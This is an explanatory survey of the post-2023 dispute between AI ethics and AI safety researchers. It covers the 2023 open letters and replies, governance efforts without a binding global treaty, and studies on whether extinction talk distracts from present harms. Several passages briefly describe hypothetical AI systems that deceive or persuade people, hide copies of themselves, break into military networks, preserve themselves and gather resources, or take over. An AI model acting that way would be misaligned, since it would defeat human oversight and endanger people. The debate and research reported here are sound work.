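# Frontier AI safety after 2023: the split among researchers and the missing global agreement

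## Frontier AI, its risks and the two research traditions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose AI model (the phrase comes from European Union law) can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, so the same model may answer a bank's customers and summarise court filings. Since 2023, researchers have argued in public over whether attention should go to the harm that AI systems already do or to a catastrophe that more advanced systems might cause. Over the same period, governments have passed differing laws, held summits and signed declarations, but they have not concluded a binding global agreement on the most capable systems.

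### Frontier models and training compute

The word "frontier" is relative. GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, was at the frontier when it came out in March 2023 but has long since left it as more capable models appeared. Legislators cannot easily attach duties to a category that keeps changing, so they have looked for a measurable quantity, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

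During training, computers feed the model text or other data in batches and slightly adjust its parameters after each batch. Parameters are the internal numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's output. The total number of operations therefore grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than 300 years for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Developers finish such runs in months only because they use thousands of chips at once.

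A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies extra duties. It is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But the figure measures only what went into the model. Better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and the figure doesn't show who will use the model or for what.

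### How a specialist dispute became political

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free website where anyone could type a question and read a fluent answer. GPT-4, a clearly stronger model, followed less than four months later. Until then, the argument over AI's risks had taken place mainly in journals, at conferences and in the occasional newspaper column. Now people outside the field, including ministers, could try the technology, and their experience gave both sides material. ChatGPT was already doing harm by stating falsehoods with confidence and making it easy for swindlers to produce plausible text. The improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4 made talk of far more capable systems sound less like fiction. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, had already described a similar double effect for deep learning, the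 technique behind these models. Its successes in the 2010s drew interest to everyday applications and made dramatic forecasts look more plausible.

Timing mattered too. The pause letter, a public call to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, appeared in the same month as GPT-4. The European Commission had already proposed an AI law in 2021, so opinions about which risks count were starting to bear on what companies must do. In March 2024 the European Parliament adopted the rules, which cover powerful systems such as ChatGPT, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

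Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, counted 135 world leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Two years of data are not enough to tell how much of the rise came from ChatGPT.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

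Participants often describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these terms hide several distinctions and that researchers misread each other as a result. They found authors who, in the same text, defined "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology is.

The most obvious distinction is between present and future harms, but a system and its effects can belong to different periods. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of decision-making software already in use. If it perpetuates an injustice, most of the harm lies in the future, because the consequences for inequality may last for generations and may be impossible to reverse. Research on such cases can fall between two camps, one that studies present effects and one that studies future systems.

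Whether a harm is certain or speculative is a separate question from whether the technology behind it exists today. Applications that collect large amounts of personal data are already visibly changing what people expect to keep private, but where those expectations will settle in thirty years is guesswork.

Prunkl and Whittlestone list autonomous weapons among the issues that people usually call near-term, along with data privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. But military AI could do far more damage than a car accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that military mistakes with AI will kill people repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces a rethink. He also said that there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. (SI, for "super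 intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Military AI therefore fits neither "near-term" nor "long-term", because it already exists and could do extreme damage, but how it would do that damage remains speculative.

A near-term harm is damage that AI systems already cause or could cause with their present abilities. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of critical systems. Existential risk is the narrower possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. An AI-assisted attack that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential, and if present models were enough to carry it out, the risk would also be near-term.

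Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the dimensions are linked in practice. Anyone who wants to work on the largest possible harms will probably have to accept more speculation, and they suggest that this tension between how extreme a harm is and how certain it is may be a central cause of the divide. The computer scientist Andrew Ng expressed one side of this tension when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. On the other side, the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI risk research, said that, other things equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people more deeply.

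These preferences reflect both factual and moral disagreements. The factual ones include how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not yet exist. The moral ones concern priorities. For example, a person who gives priority to the worst-off people alive today may choose to study discrimination whatever the forecasts say. Prunkl and Whittlestone use an exchange from 2016 to illustrate the problem with confusing different kinds of disagreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about superhuman AI, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied with a survey of experts to argue that it was not close. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its being close. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was worthwhile yet, which the survey could not settle.

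### Where AI ethics and AI safety came from

AI safety is the research tradition that aims to keep increasingly capable systems reliable and under human control. The mathematician I. J. Good raised its central worry in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to improve itself would leave human intelligence far behind, and would be the last invention people need make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Early predictions of human-level machines failed, and most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks. The worry returned to public view in 2014 with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

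Baum traced the interest in advanced AI to the old scientific ambition to build a general intelligence and to a moral argument. According to that argument, if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and since there may be vastly more of them, even a small chance of a disaster that would prevent them deserves attention. The argument is not specific to AI, and people who accept it compare AI more readily with nuclear war or climate change than with biased software.

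AI ethics is the tradition centred on bias, accountability, labour, privacy and other harms of deployed systems. It grew as machine learning spread into medicine, policing and the courts during the 2010s. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that talk of an existential threat was a distraction from the real problems of AI today, including discrimination built into software that sorts and judges people. This is an early form of the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from near-term harms. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes racial bias in sentencing wrong also leads some people to set that bias aside for the sake of future generations.

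The traditions differ in what they accept as evidence. Ethics researchers look for documented harm to identifiable people, using audits of software, court records, interviews and investigative journalism. Crawford's example of software that rated Black defendants unfavourably came from reporters' work. Safety researchers cannot observe the event they fear most, so they reason about what a more capable system would do, ask experts for probabilities, and test existing models for early signs of deception or loss of control. To sceptics, the reasoning and the probabilities seem untestable, and the tests show at most that a warning sign exists. Safety researchers answer that they cannot wait for a documented extinction. Both replies are partly fair, which helps explain why new findings have rarely ended the argument.

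"Alignment" also has different meanings. For safety researchers it usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the goals. Ethics researchers tend to ask first whose goals they are and who answers for the results. A sentencing tool that faithfully reproduces a biased court's past decisions is aligned in the narrow technical sense if its designers wanted that, but defendants still suffer the injustice. Many safety researchers would accept this point and treat the choice of goals as a further problem.

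Not everyone in the field fits into one of these two traditions. Baum wrote that some experts think both present AI and its distant future deserve attention. His "presentists" also included the many engineers who belong to neither tradition, because they build useful systems and leave the effects on society to others. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work between the camps, on the medium- and long-term effects of systems close to those in use. Baum based his account on reading, observation and conversations with the people concerned, so it can describe attitudes but not show how common they are. Later studies have tried to measure the split.

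### Declarations, commitments, standards and treaties

Promises of restraint by states and companies vary widely in how binding they are. The loosest written form is a declaration, in which governments state shared aims without accepting legal duties. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China was not a party. Some understandings are not written down at all. After a meeting in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found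 no written statement from the talks that included the agreement.

Voluntary company commitments involve the people who build the models more directly, because developers make the promises themselves, but developers can also drop them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the agreement that a group of leading executives signed in September 2026, when Trump brought them together, as dealing mainly with self-regulation.

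A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as how to test a model or report a fault, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a company has done it. Following a standard is normally optional until a law or contract requires it. The standard can then constrain a developer more than a declaration by thirty governments.

The treaty is at the top. It is the usual form of binding agreement, which creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. Signing a treaty signals support and obliges the state not to defeat its purpose in the meantime, but only ratification, which often needs a vote in parliament, makes the state a full party. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Two years after it opened for signature, the treaty was still not in force. It needed five ratifications and had one, from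 the European Union, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. For now, a treaty can therefore have less practical effect than a standard that a national law has made compulsory.

### What would count as a global agreement

An agreement on frontier AI would count as global if it met three conditions. It would need a broad membership that included the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Its duties would have to extend to frontier developers, which in a treaty means that states promise to regulate the companies under their jurisdiction. And it would need verification, so that parties could check each other's compliance. Inspectors might examine data centres, or independent testers might assess models before release. AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks,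 could do some of this work if governments gave them access and trusted each other's results.

Existing arrangements meet these conditions only partly, at best. The dialogue and AI incident-reporting channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 include both essential states but have no enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA reported that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. The company agreement of September 2026 covers developers but binds no state. Breadth is also a problem, since the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) counted 118 countries that were not party to any significant international effort to govern AI.

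At the end of 2024 no agreement met the test. United Nations members had adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact that year, but neither is a treaty. Secretary-General António Guterres later called them a mandate for the organisation's work on AI in a speech.

None meets it in late November 2026 either. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), though dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as urging them to "begin discussions". Gill had said beforehand that the proposal was neither a treaty nor regulation, Global Issues reported. The Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington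 or Beijing.

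## The open letters of 2023 and the replies to them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, opened the public exchange in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not want to halt AI development in general. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for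 safety research.

The letter had more than 2,000 signatures by the end of the month, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The count later reached 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some early signatures were false, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's, and that the institute then began to verify them.

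"More powerful than GPT-4" was not a measurable limit. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The signatories had named neither an amount of training compute nor a test of ability, so a laboratory could have trained a model much like GPT-4 and claimed to comply. This made little difference because, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) notes, no laboratory joined the pause.

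### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

Mitchell had a particular reason to object, because the institute had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models that she wrote with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published the four authors' reply on 31 March.

They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, and with its view that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these points. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data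 and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants who face automated border controls.

The reply's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong, since the signatories had raised propaganda, job losses and liability. But they did not mention the workers who filter disturbing output or the use of other people's work as training data.

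### The extinction statement and the *Nature* editorial

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, announced he was leaving Google so he could speak openly about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied on 15 May that experts had warned about present risks for years and that attention should focus on those risks.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did scholars from other fields and company executives (Brauner and Chan, 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). The statement proposed no policy, which probably helped people with different views to sign it but left unclear how much funding a "global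 priority" should receive.

The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the extract published by the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes states compete to develop AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists had too much room in the debate. But they also wrote that a race to build military AI was already raising the risk of a disastrous conflict.

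The first replies were impatient. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editors had dismissed the risk without engaging with it. In July, Price and Connelly published a longer answer, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). The same month, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a fuller case for the critics in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that extinction did not belong among the world's highest priorities, though they did not call it impossible and accepted some research on it.

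### The distraction claim

Swoboda and colleagues later examined several of the critics' arguments premise by premise. They were not disinterested, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers can still inspect their method.

In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, talk of extinction could distract people from present harms in four ways. It might increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. They found little evidence for any of these effects. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Politicians still acted on present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills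 against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

These examples show that talk of extinction did not push present harms off the agenda altogether, but not how much attention those harms would have received without the letters. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explained why the effect could go either way. If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and money, one gains only what the other loses. But alarm about AI may enlarge the pool, and some of the increase may go to ethics. He noted that the first attempts to measure the effect suggest a gain for ethics.

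Richards and colleagues made a narrower version of the claim, which holds up better. They argued that legislatures pass a limited number of laws, and that a rule written against one danger can make another harder to address. For example, a restriction on publishing AI models and training data might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to examine and could protect monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues conceded a similar trade-off in research, because removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a loss of control. The broad claim lacks support, but addressing one danger can conflict with addressing another in a particular law or budget.

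### Whether the evidence is too weak

Many critics regard extinction from AI as speculation. Richards and colleagues tried to show what would have to happen first. They argued that a superintelligent system (one far more capable than humans at almost everything) would have reason to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. To kill large numbers of people, it would also need control of weapons or something equally destructive. People could intervene at each step towards such a situation.

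Häggström answered that a system without robots could still use people, by deceiving or persuading them. Swoboda and colleagues added that a superintelligent system might make money on financial markets, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. But anyone who defines superintelligence as a vast advantage in planning, hacking and persuasion has already assumed that human safeguards will fail against it, and the argument does not show that such a system is coming.

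Their doubts about the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system at all, are more convincing. That checkpoint works only if people recognise a dangerous model before it is built and every developer then refrains from building it. New abilities have surprised developers before, and competing laboratories had just declined to pause for six months. Richards and colleagues may have been right that the checkpoints exist, but they did not show that people would use them in time.

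The positive case for worry is also incomplete. Häggström argued that machines can far exceed human abilities relevant to taking control, that this may happen fairly soon, and that such machines may acquire goals that conflict with human welfare. He defended the first claim by pointing out that evolution, which produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, is unlikely to have found the best possible design. His claim about goals relied on the theory that almost any final aim is compatible with high intelligence, and that almost any aim gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. He granted that this is not proof. The argument is enough to rebut a confident dismissal, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

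### Company interests and ideology

*Nature*'s editors claimed that doomsday talk suits technology firms, and Mitchell said that the pause letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. These claims were worth examining because the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and executives of AI companies signed the extinction statement.

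Swoboda and colleagues replied that industries with dangerous products usually play down the danger, as tobacco companies did. They also cited a complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted to profit from public fear would hardly silence its staff. But a company could warn about future systems and still resist rules on its current products. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that executives who push for self-regulation can draw attention away from present harms.

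A motive does not make a warning false. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) rightly treats the commercial value of existential risk as a separate matter from whether the risk is real. The critics' suspicion is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules alone, but it is not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked the ideas behind the warnings. They used the acronym TESCREAL for a family of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism (the project of enhancing human beings through technology), effective altruism, and longtermism (which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future). Bristow and colleagues report that some critics trace all of the safety side's concerns to eugenics. In a footnote to the pause letter, the institute had listed eugenics and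 human cloning among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had managed to pause. The DAIR authors pointed out that eugenics is a real practice that has harmed people since the nineteenth century.

Researchers on the safety side object that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people arguing for it believe. Swoboda and colleagues did not examine the ideology charge, but this objection seems right within limits. A person can oppose the deaths of the eight billion people alive now without caring about trillions of future people. The ideology matters more when someone argues that a very small chance of extinction should outrank discrimination today, because that ranking often depends on counting future lives.

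### The case against the ethics side

The strongest objection to the critics is that the proof they ask for would come too late. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cited the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggested a limit closer to that for commercial flights, roughly one serious accident in ten million, and he called even that a very crude upper bound.

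He therefore thinks the burden of proof is heavier for those who want to set the danger aside. They must be extremely sure, and the editors of *Nature* had no body of expertise that could have made them that sure.

Richards and colleagues had compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment outweighs every ordinary consideration, however unlikely the punishment. Governments know that an asteroid could destroy civilisation, yet they spend little on preventing it because other problems are more pressing. Price anticipated the objection and answered that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on those estimates, which researchers dispute. It defeats the advice to stop talking about doomsday, but it does not settle how much money the subject should get, which was what Richards and colleagues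 were arguing about.

The ethics side can also reply that present harms can be irreversible too, for a person wrongly imprisoned or a society that loses its free press, so the same rule of caution would apply to those harms.

Several of the ethics side's demands are plainly not hard to turn into working rules. An inspector can check whether a company has documented its training data much more easily than whether a model is safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Giving affected people a say is harder, because someone must decide who represents them and what happens when they disagree. Bristow and colleagues note that there is no simple way to combine many people's preferences into a collective one. They suggest new processes for public input into product design and into fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behaviour, but do not claim to have a finished method.

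Häggström, who placed himself mostly in the safety camp, wrote that ethicists who dismiss existential risk seldom explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. He added that calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethicists' side. He based both claims on his own reading and conversations. The article by Richards and colleagues is one clear exception to the first, since it gives its reasons at length. Hinton showed disdain in the other direction in 2023, when he said that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious".

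### Decisive and accumulative risk

Several critics say the danger comes from human failings, such as recklessness, greed and credulity, and conclude that society can prevent an AI catastrophe by dealing with those. Swoboda and colleagues replied that this advice is empty if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, and that finding out which failings matter may require studying extreme scenarios. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a more careful version of the critics' underlying idea that ordinary harms could lead to disaster.

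*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the possibility that a single system, such as a superintelligence that takes over, suddenly causes damage that spreads nearly everywhere and kills humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. Accumulative risk is the possibility that many systems each disrupt part of society, and that these smaller disruptions reinforce one another and gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

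Her example is set in 2040. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Fabricated video has made people doubt every source of news. They censor themselves because they are constantly watched, and automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem is serious, but societies could survive any one of them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot organise a response because too few people believe what they are told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

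Kasirzadeh offered the story as a thought experiment, not a forecast. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how a local crisis spreads, but societies survived it, so it doesn't support the last and most important step, from a worldwide crisis to an irreversible one. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She regards the complexity as realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations, while acknowledging that the hypothesis still needs such testing.

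Her distinction changes the dispute over resources because, if harms can add up in this way, researchers who study disinformation or surveillance are also working on existential risk, and safety researchers have their own reason to care about the results. Brauner and Chan had made a related point in 2023, arguing that addressing present problems could help prevent extinction threats. The two routes still call for different institutions. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh proposes central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators do.

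Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted her account. People who expect superintelligence within a few years would still put controlling it first, and many ethics researchers would object to treating discrimination as important only because it contributes to some later collapse.

### From a pause to "pacing"

The Future of Life Institute soon moved closer to its critics on some points. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with the campaign group Encode Justice that asked for American policies against both present and future harms. The institute's superintelligence statement followed in the autumn of 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as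 for the pause letter. The ban was also a stricter demand than the pause, since it had conditions for ending but no end date. Requiring public support gave people outside the laboratories a role that the pause letter had not spelled out.

Employees of AI developers published the next major statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. They reasoned that no company or country could slow down alone. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

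A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Other signatories worked at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). These firms employ far more people than signed, so the list shows that some of their senior staff are worried, but not that most of their employees are.

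OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi that supports it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials and that his company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI has also called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The statement asked less of laboratories than the signatories had in 2023, when they called for an immediate stop. It left laboratories free to continue until governments had built the means to slow everyone.

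In September 2026 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title echoes the employees' statement. Earlier that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to a creature so slow that it takes a day to say hello. The Decoder read that earlier essay as a plan for cooperation mainly among democracies, which would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. Such an alliance could slow its own laboratories. But if no country can slow the frontier alone, as the employees argued, the alliance would eventually need an understanding with China, which it was meant to exclude.

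The four "Stochastic Parrots" authors have shown no sign of changing their view of the 2023 letter. Faster progress since then weakens the complaint that capable systems are imaginary, but it does not answer their objections about labour, data and power. Some laboratory employees have taken up causes close to theirs. In the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. "Pacing the Frontier" is further from what the four asked for, because only employees of AI companies could sign it. This excluded the artists and gig workers they had wanted to bring into the conversation.

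## Three studies that measured the split

The letters and replies of 2023 show only what a few dozen prominent people thought of one another's priorities. Researchers have since used survey experiments to try to measure how the public reacts to talk of extinction. They have also analyzed several thousand academic papers to see whether the thousands of less visible researchers in the two traditions write together, read each other or quarrel.

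### What doomsday headlines do to readers

If the distraction claim holds for ordinary readers, people who have just read that AI may wipe out humanity should worry less about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so they could not pick the most flattering outcome afterwards.

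The study divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with the opening lines of its story. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, another read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

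The main question changed between experiments. In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated AI's "capability", defined as how likely it was to cause, or be able to cause, a given harm. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this wording might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately the "likelihood" of the harm within ten years and its "impact", meaning how significant it would be if it happened. In June, 4,800 Americans rated capability, likelihood and impact.

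The existential headlines did raise fears of existential risk. They increased the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms, which is what the distraction claim is about, was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
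| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had made no difference. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, about three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no effect were real, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

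Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 supports the distraction claim. Readers of existential headlines thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The adjusted P of 0.051 is just above the usual limit, but that limit is only a convention. A stronger reason to doubt the result is that Study 3, with a larger sample, found a small rise instead. Its coefficient and unadjusted P-value (0.45) imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which does not include Study 2's fall of 0.42. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and people rated every statement, whereas in Study 2 they rated one randomly chosen statement per category. Either difference could account for part of the gap between the results.

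The other six estimates point towards more worry about immediate harms, although only the one from Study 1 is clear after the adjustment. Participants in Study 3 also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaign and policy groups, write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see themselves in the story. If they are right, it is harder to make the public worry about extinction than about other issues.

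The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is different from seeing years of news coverage. They could also rate every harm a ten without having to choose between them, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction has less space for one about bias. And they were members of the public, so the results are not direct evidence about funders, legislators or editors, whose attention the critics worried about most. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

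### Money, searches and laws after spring 2023

Grants give some idea of what funders did. In August 2023, less than three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline. A rapid loss of funding looks unlikely, although foundations often take months to decide on a grant and may have planned some of these grants before the letters.

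Public interest in the ethics side also mostly held up. Google searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half as much, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before.

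These increases are hard to interpret because ChatGPT was drawing people to every AI topic at the time. After an adjustment for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk show no clear link with searches for most ethics topics and organisations. They are associated with slightly fewer searches for copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League. The copyright result is the only plausible sign that existential risk distracted people from AI ethics, and it is weak evidence because copyright covers much more than AI.

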